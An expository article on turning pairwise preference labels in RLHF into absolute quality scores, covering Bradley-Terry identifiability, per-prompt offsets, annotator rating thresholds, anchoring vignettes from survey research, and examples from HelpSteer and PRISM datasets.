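# Absolute quality from pairwise preference labels: anchoring vignettes and fixed reference responses

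## Relative labels and absolute judgments

Developers train AI chatbots partly on people's opinions of their answers, most commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a language model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a human annotator picks the better response from a pair. This recorded choice is called a pairwise preference label. Developers use many thousands of these labels to train a reward model, which gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

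Pairwise preference labels are relative. An annotator who prefers one response to another may think both excellent or both useless, and the label is the same either way. Annotators can express absolute quality by rating a single response on a numbered or worded scale, but people use scales differently, so one annotator's 4 may be another's 3. Survey researchers have worked on this problem for decades. One of their remedies is the anchoring vignette, a short fixed description that every respondent rates, so that differences between the ratings reveal differences in how people use the scale.

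### How developers collect preference labels

Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the largest decision in collecting preference data is whether to use rankings or ratings, and common practice is to train on rankings. In an early Anthropic interface, the annotator talked with the model and then chose between two possible answers. Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, also offers a tie. Many interfaces ask how much better the preferred response is, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early scale had eight points, so it had no midpoint for a tie. Its researchers, like others, reduced each annotator's judgment to a binary signal before training the reward model.

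Ratings are often converted into pairs too. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, began with ratings of several responses to each prompt. Lambert describes a simple way to turn such ratings into preference data, which is to pair the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. A 5 paired with a 4 then gets the same kind of label as a 2 paired with a 1. The preferred answer only has to be better than the other one, and a model can still learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong.

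Developers accept this loss because comparisons are easier to make. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1, but may be confident about which of two responses is more accurate or safer. Annotators also tend to agree more often when they compare responses than when they score them from 1 to 5, which *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) attributes to comparison being the simpler task. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) adopts pairwise comparison for language-model judges for a similar reason, as absolute scores are prone to subjectivity and inconsistent scaling.

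Comparing responses is easier than scoring them individually, but the comparisons can still be unreliable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found high rates of inconsistency among qualified human evaluators judging complex, high-quality responses. Some of their choices were intransitive, meaning that a person preferred A to B and B to C, but C to A. Giving each response a single score cannot reproduce such a cycle, so any method that turns comparisons into scores has to treat it as noise.

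### From labels to scores

The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If responses a and b to the same prompt have scores r_a and r_b, then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b))).

Suppose r_a is 2 and r_b is 1. The difference is 1, so the probability that an annotator chooses response a is 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

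Developers train a reward model on the labeled pairs by adjusting it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the annotator's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose a and 1.31 if the annotator chose b, so an unlikely label changes the scores more than a likely one. Zhao describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

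Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same 0.73 and the same penalties. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single Bradley-Terry score has no probabilistic meaning. A score of 2 does not give the probability that the response is correct, and nothing in the training makes it a good or bad score.

### How a rating arises

To rate something, a person has to decide where each category begins and ends, which a comparison does not require. The standard account of this extra step comes from survey research. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) illustrates it with a hypothetical questionnaire that asks people whether they are elderly, middle-aged, young adults or children, without asking for a date of birth. Respondents know their own age well enough, but a person who might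 count as elderly from 40 in a country with low life expectancy would be middle-aged elsewhere. The answers therefore depend on where each respondent draws the lines as well as on age.

Those lines are response thresholds, the levels at which a given person moves from one category to the next. In King and colleagues' model, a person perceives a level of the thing being measured, with some random error. The person reports category k when the perceived level falls between their own thresholds τ_(k−1) and τ_k, and the researcher sees only that category.

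The same account fits an annotator who rates AI responses. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 10, and Ana's thresholds between ratings are at 2, 4, 6 and 8, while Ben, who is stricter, has his at 3, 5, 7 and 9. Both perceive one response at 6.5 and another at 7.5. Ana rates both responses 4, while Ben rates them 3 and 4. Someone who saw only the ratings would wrongly conclude that Ana and Ben disagree about the quality of the weaker response and that Ana sees no difference between the two. If Ana and Ben instead compare the responses directly, both pick the better one, because comparing two perceived levels does not involve the thresholds.

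This is probably a large part of why comparisons produce better agreement. It also shows what they cost. Ana and Ben would make the same choice between responses at 1.5 and 2.5, which both of them consider poor. Comparison removes the distortion that thresholds introduce, and the information about level goes with it. (Asking *how much* better one response is brings thresholds back, since "much better" starts at a different gap for different people.)

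### Three meanings of "absolute"

An absolute measure of quality can mean any of three things, and a method can provide one without the others.

**A common scale across prompts.** Suppose a reward model gives scores of 3 and 1 to two answers to a cooking question, and 2 and 0 to two answers to a legal question. A developer who keeps the best two of the four keeps one answer from each prompt. Adding 4 to both legal scores leaves the order and the Bradley-Terry probabilities within each prompt unchanged, but the developer now keeps both legal answers. A constant added to the scores of all responses to one prompt is called a prompt offset, and the developer cannot detect it from pairwise labels within prompts.

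The offset matters to a developer who filters a large pool of responses for training data, though not to one who only wants the best answer to each question. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They trained one reward model to match both the average rating of each prompt's responses and the differences within the prompt, and an otherwise identical model to match only the differences. At the larger of two model sizes, the differences-only model was slightly better at ordering responses to the same prompt, with 76.1 percent of pairs correct against 75.3. But when each model selected the top 30 percent of responses from 1,123 test prompts, the differences-only model's selection had an average rating 0.118 points lower. The gap is modest on a scale of 0 to 4, but it had the same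 sign in all five matched pairs of training runs. The ratings used to compare the selections came from human annotators, so they include any differences in the raters' thresholds.

A common scale can rank responses and still lack a zero point that separates acceptable ones from unacceptable ones. Developers need that zero point when they must decide whether to show an answer at all, or whether to pass the question to a stronger model or a person. For such uses, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends an additional step that converts reward scores into probabilities. A zero point for every prompt would also remove the prompt offset, provided that the standard for "acceptable" is as strict for a legal answer as for a recipe.

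**A unit that means the same for every annotator.** The step from 3 to 4 on a rating scale may cover a wide range of quality for one person and a narrow one for another. Pairwise labels have a version of this problem, because the unit of a Bradley-Terry score depends on how consistently people choose. Suppose a careful annotator picks the better of two responses 90 percent of the time and a hurried one picks it 65 percent of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted separately to each person's labels would put the responses 2.2 units apart for the careful annotator and 0.6 for the hurried one, although both people may see the same difference in quality. An annotator's discrimination is how sharply their choices respond to a given difference in quality.

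### Two senses of calibration

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that work on RLHF uses "calibrated" in several senses. They use the statistical sense, in which predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. A reward model has good probability calibration if, among all the pairs where it gives one response a 70 percent chance of being preferred, annotators choose that response about 70 percent of the time.

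Cross-prompt calibration is agreement between scores and externally judged quality when the responses compared come from different prompts. This meaning is closer to the one used in recommender-systems research, where, as Thies and colleagues point out, calibration means aligning predicted scores with a user's underlying scores. The selection test in *Poolwise* is relevant to this kind of calibration.

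Neither kind implies the other. Adding 4 to the legal scores in the earlier example changes no predicted preference, so probability calibration is unchanged, but comparisons between the cooking and legal answers become wrong. If a model is right on both counts, multiplying all its scores by 3 preserves the ranking of responses across prompts but makes its predictions overconfident. Where it used to predict 73 percent, it now predicts 95 percent, while annotators still choose the favorite 73 percent of the time.

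Both also differ from accuracy, the share of pairs that a model puts in the right order. Thies and colleagues found that reward models' probability calibration correlated strongly, but not perfectly, with accuracy on a popular benchmark. A finding that a method "improves calibration" may therefore not show whether its scores are comparable across prompts, so it helps to check which quantity the researchers measured.

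### Reported illness in Kerala, Bihar and the United States

Survey researchers met the problem of absolute levels in self-reported health, where the errors are easy to see. King and colleagues begin from a 2002 comparison by the economist Amartya Sen. The state of Kerala had India's highest literacy and longevity, but also by far its highest rate of reported illness. In states such as Bihar, where lives were short and medical facilities poor, people reported the least illness. Americans reported more illness than people in Kerala, disease by disease. Taken at face value, these reports would make Bihar the healthiest of the three places and the United States the least healthy.

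The pattern within India has lasted. Bramhankar, Dhar and Sharma (2024), in *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*, compared reported illness across four national surveys from 1995 to 2018, and Kerala had the highest rate in every one. Its rate in 2018 was 294 per 1,000 people, while the paper's four categories of illness for Bihar add up to about 25 per 1,000. In the 2025 survey, 39.7 percent of people in Kerala reported an ailment in the previous 15 days, against 9.9 percent in Bihar, according to Down To Earth's *Rapidly greying Kerala and Bengal have the highest number of sick people*.

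The gap could also have causes other than thresholds. Kerala's population is older, and older people are ill more often. Age cannot account for the whole gap, because South First's *Kerala's healthcare paradox* (2026) reports that among people aged 15 to 29 the rate was 17 percent in Kerala and 4.5 percent nationally. Better access to doctors also matters, separately from thresholds, because someone diagnosed with high blood pressure knows of an illness that an undiagnosed neighbor does not perceive. To isolate differences in reporting, researchers need some other measure of health. In *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, Chen and Mahal (2010) used the 1995–96 survey, which included objective indicators of disability and ill health alongside people's own assessments. They found that region generally had a significant effect on how older women perceived their health.

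Without such a measure, even a change over time in one country is hard to interpret. The share of Indians who reported an ailment rose from 7.5 percent in 2017–18 to 13.1 percent in 2025, according to the National Statistics Office's *Press Note on Survey on Household Social Consumption* (2026). The press note presented the rise as a sign of earlier detection, but more disease or a greater readiness to mention minor complaints would also raise the figure.

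Preference data have a similar gap. Survey respondents rate only their own health, and annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, never a legal answer with a recipe. In both cases, the separate groups have no common object of judgment to connect them. Anchoring vignettes supply one in surveys by having everyone rate the same cases. The vignettes correct the rating each respondent gives, however distorted, but an annotator who only picks the better of two responses has given no rating to correct. Can vignettes still supply what pairwise labels lack, and what would annotators have to do differently for them to work?

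## What pairwise comparisons leave undetermined

Vignettes are worth adding to preference data only if they supply information that more pairwise labels would not. Labeling more pairs reduces some uncertainty about quality, but it cannot distinguish between sets of scores that predict exactly the same labels. A quantity is identified if, in principle, no other value would predict the data equally well. Under the Bradley-Terry model, pairwise labels identify the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt, but not how high or low that prompt's scores are as a group.

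### A constant that cancels

Write σ(z) for 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), so that the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing a over b is σ(r_a − r_b). The likelihood of a set of labels is the product of these probabilities, with one factor σ(r_w − r_l) for each label, where w is the response the annotator chose and l the other one. Now add a constant c to every score. Each factor becomes

σ((r_w + c) − (r_l + c)) = σ(r_w − r_l),

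which is what it was before. The product is therefore the same for every value of c, and the labels give no reason to prefer one value to another.

Statisticians usually fix the free constant by adopting a rule. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions two common rules, which are to make all the scores sum to zero or to set one chosen item's score to zero. Neither rule changes any predicted choice. A single free constant does little harm when all the items are on one scale. For example, a ranking of tennis players stays the same if every player gains 100 points.

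### A constant for every prompt

Preference data for reward models leave far more undetermined than a single additive constant. In a comparison graph, each response is a point, and a line joins any two responses that an annotator has compared. Fang and colleagues define identification relative to this graph. A rule such as sum-to-zero determines all the scores only if the graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines links every pair of responses. In ordinary preference data, every line joins two responses to the same prompt. No path leads from a recipe to a legal answer, so the graph has at least one separate piece for each prompt.

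Each piece has its own free constant. Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x, let c(x) be any function of the prompt alone, and define r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For any two responses a and b to prompt x,

r′(x, a) − r′(x, b) = r(x, a) − r(x, b),

so r and r′ give every label the same probability. Zhao states this as a proposition about reward models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a widely used alternative to RLHF, goes a step further and defines two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt.

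The converse is also true. Suppose two reward functions give the same probability for every compared pair. Because σ always rises with its argument, equal probabilities mean equal score differences. The two functions must then differ by the same amount at both ends of each line, and so by the same amount throughout a connected piece. If annotators have linked all the responses to a prompt, the prompt offset is therefore the only thing left open, as long as the amount of noise in their choices is fixed. (If a prompt has four responses and annotators compared only A with B and C with D, that prompt has two pieces and two free constants.)

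Two responses to each of 10,000 prompts have 20,000 scores in total. The labels can determine the difference between the two scores for each prompt, which leaves 10,000 free offsets, one for each prompt. Relabeling the same pairs makes the estimated differences more precise but does not remove any offsets, and each new prompt adds another.

A small example shows the consequence. The last column adds 4 to both scores for prompt 2.

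| Response | Score | Score after the shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt 1, answer A | 2 | 2 |
| Prompt 1, answer B | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt 2, answer C | −1 | 3 |
| Prompt 2, answer D | −2 | 2 |

Every gap within a prompt is 1, so the probability of choosing A over B, or C over D, is σ(1) = 0.731 in both columns. If one annotator chooses A and another chooses C, the likelihood of the two labels is 0.731 × 0.731 = 0.534 either way. The best two responses overall are A and B before the shift. Afterwards C is the best, A and D tie for second place, and B is last. (Adding 5 would give both places to prompt 2.)

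Public leaderboards such as Arena also apply the Bradley-Terry model to comparisons within prompts, but they produce a common scale because, as Fang and colleagues explain, the items being compared are the language models themselves. Each model is compared with many others over many prompts, which connects the graph. The leaderboard therefore gives each model a score, with one free constant for the whole table, but it does not score individual responses.

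### Connecting the graph

If annotators compare responses only within each prompt, a separate constant can be added to each prompt's scores without changing the predicted preferences. Comparing responses to two prompts that are not yet connected removes one of these free offsets. If the responses within each prompt are already connected, joining K prompts takes at least K − 1 such comparisons.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested labels of this kind. A language model generated two responses to each training prompt, and a strong reward model labeled the comparisons in place of a human annotator. Reward models trained on comparisons across prompts outperformed those trained on comparisons within prompts. The more similar the two responses to a prompt were, the larger the advantage, which suggests that much of the benefit came from more informative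 pairs and not only from a common scale. The simulated annotator also already scored every response on one scale. A person asked whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre contract has no such scale, so the experiment doesn't show how reliable human labels across prompts would be.

Connecting the graph settles the offsets in principle, but the estimates may still be infinite. If a response wins all its comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as its score rises, so no finite score maximizes it. Fang and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 proof that the maximum-likelihood scores are finite and unique only if, for every division of the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other.

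A pair of responses with a single label always fails this test, because one response has won every time. Without constraints on the scores, the best-fitting gap between them would be infinite. Statisticians usually respond with a prior, an assumption about which scores are plausible before any labels arrive. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for ranking students' work from pairwise comparisons and tests it on synthetic data. The paper notes that estimates can become unstable when the graph is sparse or poorly connected, and that priors steady them. A prior also produces a value for the offset between two unconnected prompts, but that value comes entirely from the prior.

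### The unit and the noise

The usual formula also contains a choice of unit. Include the annotators' discrimination β (the sharpness of their choices), and the probability of choosing a over b becomes

σ(β(r_a − r_b)).

The probability depends only on the product of β and the gap between the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 with β = 1 give a probability of 0.731, and so do scores of 20 and 10 with β = 0.1. Multiplying every score by m and dividing β by m leaves the likelihood unchanged. The standard model sets β to 1, so a gap of one unit means that annotators choose the better response 73.1 percent of the time. Estimating β as well requires fixing the scale of the scores in some other way.

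Choices between two responses contain information about the distance between them because annotators are inconsistent. If annotators always chose the better response, a tiny gap and an enormous one would produce identical labels. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Noiseless comparisons reveal only an order, while noisy comparisons of the Bradley-Terry kind also reveal the size of differences. They caution that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, in which every pair gets many labels.

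Real datasets seldom have many labels for each pair, so a reward model has to infer most reward gaps by generalizing from other pairs. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) adds signals of how strong each preference is, such as how quickly the annotator answered. It ranks comparisons by these signals within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by the same annotator, and trains the model to give stronger preferences larger gaps. In simulations with artificial response times, it matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model while using 61 to 83 percent as much data. This helps with estimating gaps, but even exact gaps between answers to one prompt don't determine that prompt's offset, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

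Scores can drift even when the noise level is fixed. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences, and the models learned the thresholds between grades along with the scores. Unless constrained further, the scores grew without limit during training. A penalty on large thresholds kept the scores bounded, and a stronger penalty made them somewhat smaller. Whether a score of 5 is large in such a model therefore depends partly on the penalty strength the developer chose.

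### When some responses are harder to judge

So far every response has been equally easy to judge. The model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 can relax this. Each time a person looks at response a, they perceive its average quality μ_a plus a random error, normally distributed with standard deviation s_a. They choose whichever response looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent,

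P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When all the standard deviations are equal, this behaves much like the Bradley-Terry model. When they differ, gap and noise become hard to separate. A gap of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 1 gives a probability of 0.84, and so does a gap of 2 with a combined standard deviation of 2. Perhaps the first pair consists of short factual answers, which people judge easily, and the second of long technical ones, which they judge poorly. A Bradley-Terry model would report the same gap for both, although the real gap in the second pair is twice as large.

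Telling these cases apart would take at least four responses to the same prompt. With n responses, there are n averages and n standard deviations, and fixing the offset and the unit leaves 2n − 2 unknowns. Annotators can supply at most one choice frequency for each pair, or n(n − 1)/2 in all. Two responses give one frequency for two unknowns, and three responses give three frequencies for four unknowns. With four responses there are six of each, and each of the six pairs would need many labels.

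*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that RLHF commonly learns only the score and drops the variation specific to each response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of a more general model of uncertain scores, under particular assumptions about the score distributions. Relaxing those assumptions can change the estimated distances between responses to the same prompt, but it leaves the prompt's offset undetermined because a constant added to every μ for that prompt still cancels.

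### Where a reward model's offsets come from

Although the labels don't determine the offsets, a trained reward model gives a definite score to any response to any prompt because it is a single function with the same parameters for all of them, as Fang and colleagues describe. Training adjusts those parameters to fit score differences between responses to the same prompt, and this sets the levels of the scores as a by-product.

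A simple reward model might multiply one feature of a response by a weight. Suppose the feature is the share of the user's questions that the response answers, and annotators' choices within prompts lead to a weight of 4. Two responses that answer all and three quarters of the questions then score 4 and 3. For another prompt, two responses that answer half and a quarter score 2 and 1. The second pair's lower scores are reasonable if completeness matters equally for both prompts. But suppose the feature is length, and annotators prefer the longer of two answers to the same question. The model will then give high scores to any response to a question that calls for a long answer.

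A feature of the prompt alone, such as its topic, is a third case. It has the same value for both responses in a pair, so its weight cancels and does not affect the likelihood of the labels. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, prove a similar result for a method that estimates how much a person values each of several qualities. Choices give direct information only about the combinations of qualities that differ between the compared outputs. In a deep network, the same parameters process both the prompt and the response, so training on differences does change the offsets, but nothing in the likelihood moves them toward the right values.

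Differences in a reward model's scores between prompts may still be partly right, even though pairwise labels don't determine them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much of the variation in scores was between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On the HelpSteer2 validation set, the share between prompts was 45 to 64 percent for three reward models trained on pairwise labels, but approximately zero for human ratings of the same responses. Some of the extra variation was related to prompt length. In one check, all 17 released models gave lower average scores to responses to the longer half of the prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while the human ratings showed no clear difference.

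On the original HelpSteer, average human ratings do differ between prompts, and the models' offsets partly reflected those differences. The researchers split each prompt's four responses in half and compared the models' average score for one half with the average human rating of the other. Across prompts, the two averages correlated at 0.22 to 0.31 for six reward models. The human ratings of the two halves correlated at 0.38, so the models came fairly close to what was achievable. However, three of the six had trained on ratings of single responses, which do contain information about level. A developer with only pairwise labels could not have run this check, because it needs ratings.

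### Which decisions depend on the offset

Whether a free offset matters depends on how the scores are used. Skalse and colleagues give a general test, in which a use of the scores can tolerate the ambiguity if all the reward functions that would produce the same data lead to the same result. For pairwise labels within prompts, with the noise fixed, those functions differ only by a constant added to each prompt's scores, and the constant can vary between prompts. A use is therefore safe if adding these constants never changes its outcome.

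Their own theorems about comparisons leave less undetermined than this. The theorems concern an agent that moves through a series of states, and an annotator who can compare sequences with different starting states. Noisy comparisons of complete sequences then determine the sequences' total rewards up to one shared constant. In RLHF, the prompt corresponds to the starting state. Annotators never compare responses to different prompts, so each prompt has its own undetermined constant.

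The table applies the test to common uses of reward scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give a similar list that covers about half of them.

| Use of the scores | Can a prompt offset change the result? |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing the best of n responses to one prompt | No |
| Comparing two systems' average scores on the same prompts | No |
| Training a language model with a KL penalty | No, the optimum is the same |
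| Choosing within a prompt by a weighted sum of several reward scores | No |
| Choosing within a prompt by the minimum or median of several reward scores | Yes |
| Training on a nonlinear transformation of the score | Yes |
| Keeping the top share of responses from many prompts | Yes |
| Accepting any response above a fixed threshold | Yes |
| Abstaining, or calling a stronger model, below a fixed threshold | Yes |
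| Comparing average scores on different prompts | Yes |

If the mix of users' questions changes from one month to the next, the average reward can rise or fall while the quality of the answers stays the same.

**Training with a KL penalty.** During RLHF, a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting version. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives the best achievable model in closed form:

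π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model writes response y to prompt x, λ is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(x) to the score of every response to x multiplies both the exponential and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/λ), so the factor cancels. Suppose the starting model writes only C and D from the earlier example, each half the time, and λ is 1. The optimal model then writes C 73.1 percent of the time, whether the scores of C and D are −1 and −2 or 3 and 2.

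The offset can still make the optimum harder to reach. According to the paper, without a suitable term to normalize the rewards for each prompt, the estimated direction of improvement can vary greatly from sample to sample and make learning unstable. Developers often subtract a baseline to reduce this variation.

The paper's own method trains the language model directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. This works because Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. The trained model defines an implicit reward, λ · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). The requirement that the model's probabilities for each prompt sum to 1 determines this reward's offset. A threshold on the reward would therefore depend on an offset unrelated to whether the answers are good.

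**Nonlinear transformations.** Developers may want to reward improving a bad answer more than polishing a good one. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers the function log σ(r), which is steep at low scores and nearly flat at high ones. Wang and colleagues warn that any nonlinear transformation is sensitive to the undetermined offset. In the example, log σ gives C and D values of −1.31 and −2.13 before the shift, and −0.05 and −0.13 after it. With these values as rewards, the optimal model writes C 69 percent of the time before the shift and 52 percent after it, although the labels are the same. Wang and colleagues remove the offset by subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt before applying the function.

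**Combining reward models.** When a developer adds up scores from several reward models, the models' offsets don't affect choices within a prompt, because they add up to another constant. The offsets can affect those choices if a cautious developer instead compares responses by their lowest score. Suppose one model gives responses A and B scores of 2 and 1, and a second gives them 0 and 0.5. The lowest score is 0 for A and 0.5 for B, so the developer picks B. Adding 3 to both of the second model's scores changes none of its preferences, but the lowest score becomes 2 for A and 1 for B, so the developer picks A.

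Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Helping or Herding?* when they combined five reward models at a time to reduce reward hacking, in which a language model gets high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors. They observe that the median or minimum of the five scores is meaningless if each reward model has its own offsets.

### Penalties that pull scores toward zero

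Eisenstein and colleagues' solution was to add a small penalty to the training of each reward model. For each labeled pair, the penalty is

η · (r(x, a) + r(x, b))²,

where η is a small positive number. It is zero when the two scores are equally far above and below zero. If the scores were free numbers, the likelihood would determine the gap and the penalty would determine only the midpoint. Both prompts in the example would end up with scores of 0.5 and −0.5.

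Centering the scores with a penalty is sensible for an ensemble, because all the members then follow the same convention and their scores for a prompt can be compared, but it adds no information about quality. Annotators might prefer the better of two excellent answers as often as the better of two useless ones, and the penalty would then give both pairs the same scores. Scores centered this way would be comparable across prompts only if the labeled pairs had the same average quality for every prompt. When all the responses come from one language model, a positive score means roughly that a response is better than the model's usual response to that prompt, which may be good if the prompt asks for a recipe and poor if it asks a legal question.

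Other ways of centering have the same limitation. *Direct Preference Optimization* mentions earlier work that normalized rewards to average zero for each prompt, and a prior centered on zero would have roughly the same effect on scores fitted as free parameters. In a real reward model, the centering is only approximate. The parameters are shared and the penalty is small, so the offsets for new prompts still depend on how the network generalizes.

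Developers who only need to order responses within prompts can do without the penalty. *BaseReward* (2025), which presents a reward model for text and images, tested a similar penalty with weights from 0 to 0.1 and left it out of the default training recipe. This omission would not lower accuracy on a benchmark that compares responses within prompts, because the result is the same for every set of offsets.

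To learn the offsets, a developer needs data that depend on them, such as ratings of single responses. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on judgments of individual responses do not have this ambiguity. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show why for models trained to minimize the squared difference between score and rating. If a prompt's scores match its ratings on average, adding a constant c to all the scores raises the average squared error by c², so training penalizes any shift.

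However, ratings depend on each annotator's thresholds, which comparisons avoid. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two data sources are ambiguous in ways that don't include each other, they leave less undetermined together than either does alone. Pairwise labels and ratings seem to meet this condition, since the labels supply the differences within prompts and the ratings supply the levels. But if a strict annotator rated the legal answers and a lenient one rated the recipes, the offsets between prompts would reflect the annotators' strictness as well as the quality of the answers.

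## How annotators differ in their use of a scale

Annotators differ in how strict they are, how well they notice small differences in quality, and what they want from an answer. Asking them to compare responses removes only some of these differences.

### Four kinds of difference

Three responses have qualities of 2.6, 4.6 and 6.6 on the earlier scale from 0 to 10. Ana's thresholds are at 2, 4, 6 and 8, so without random error she rates the responses 2, 3 and 4.

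Ben's thresholds are all one point higher, so he gives 1, 2 and 3. Clara's are closer together, at 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5, and she gives 1, 3 and 5. Dev has Ana's thresholds but reads in a hurry. His perception varies more from one occasion to the next, so his discrimination is lower. Eva also has Ana's thresholds, but she wants brief answers, while Ana wants detailed ones. To Eva, the three responses have quality 6.6, 4.6 and 2.6. Discrimination, shown in the last column of the table, is 0.3 for Dev and 1 for everyone else.

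| Annotator | Difference from Ana | Ratings without random error | Chance of preferring the third response to the second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | None | 2, 3, 4 | 88% |
| Ben | Shifted thresholds | 1, 2, 3 | 88% |
| Clara | Compressed scale | 1, 3, 5 | 88% |
| Dev | Lower discrimination | 2, 3, 4 | 65% |
| Eva | Real disagreement | 4, 3, 2 | 12% |

Ben and Clara rate differently from Ana but choose exactly as she does. To see why, write u_i(a) for the quality that annotator i sees in response a on average, and x_i(a) for what they perceive on one occasion, including random error. Let the annotator's thresholds be

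τ_(i,k) = s_i + w_i · t_k,

where the t_k are Ana's thresholds, s_i is a shift, and w_i is a positive number that stretches or compresses the scale. (Ben has s = 1 and w = 1, and Clara has s = 2.5 and w = 0.5.) Annotator i gives rating k when (x_i(a) − s_i)/w_i lies between t_(k−1) and t_k, so the rating depends on both s_i and w_i. In a comparison on the same scale, the annotator chooses a over b when

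(x_i(a) − s_i)/w_i > (x_i(b) − s_i)/w_i.

The shift cancels, and multiplying both sides by w_i leaves x_i(a) > x_i(b). With the usual Bradley-Terry noise, the probability of this is

σ(β_i(u_i(a) − u_i(b))).

Pairwise labels still depend on the annotator's discrimination β_i and their own opinion of the two responses. They avoid the main problem with survey ratings, but only because comparing two responses cancels the absolute level of quality along with the annotator's shift.

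Ratings carry information about the level of quality, but mix it with the annotator's thresholds. If Ben had Ana's thresholds but thought every response was one point worse than she does, he would still give 1, 2 and 3. Ratings alone can't distinguish a strict standard from a low opinion of the responses, or closely spaced thresholds from a perception that the responses are further apart.

Knowing an annotator's background may not help much in predicting how they use a scale. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), survey respondents used sliders to show how far apart they considered adjacent answer categories. The distances varied from person to person, but mostly not with demographics. However, highly educated respondents reported slightly smaller distances at the lower end of the scale.

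### Ratings of AI responses

HelpSteer's annotators typically rated four responses to a prompt. In its successor, HelpSteer2, annotators saw a prompt with two responses and rated each on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) explains that the same annotators then stated a preference between the two. They chose among six options, ranging from the first response being "much better" to the second being "much better", with no tie. A seventh option, "Neither response is valid", was for pairs too bad to be worth comparing. It was the only option in the preference step that expressed an absolute judgment, and the researchers excluded those answers from the data.

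Three to five annotators judged most pairs. Following the HelpSteer2 procedure, the researchers kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and averaged them, then dropped pairs where these three were more than two points apart. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.843 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This filtering treats every outlier as an error, so when researchers apply it to ratings, it removes outlying scores whether the annotator was strict, careless or had a different idea of helpfulness.

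The unfiltered figure of 0.489 also shows how much disagreement remains in comparisons. Thresholds for helpfulness cannot affect which response an annotator prefers, so the disagreement must come from how well annotators discriminate between responses, real differences of opinion, or different thresholds for "much better".

Wang and colleagues also found that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, since one rating category covers a range of quality. Yet a reward model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark that compares responses to the same prompt, while the best model trained from scratch on the preferences scored 92.7. After the filtering, differences in thresholds seem to have done little harm to the ordering within prompts, though the benchmark doesn't test whether the levels were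 right.

PRISM is better suited to studying differences between raters because its participants had no guidelines on what makes a response good. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Participants rated responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the interface recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them.

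In 40 cases, two or more participants happened to rate exactly the same response to exactly the same prompt. The highest and lowest scores differed by 35.4 points on average. When one participant rated identical responses, the scores differed by 5.8 points on average, and by 1 point in the median case. (Most of these duplicates answered a single prompt, so the second figure probably understates how much a person's ratings vary over time.)

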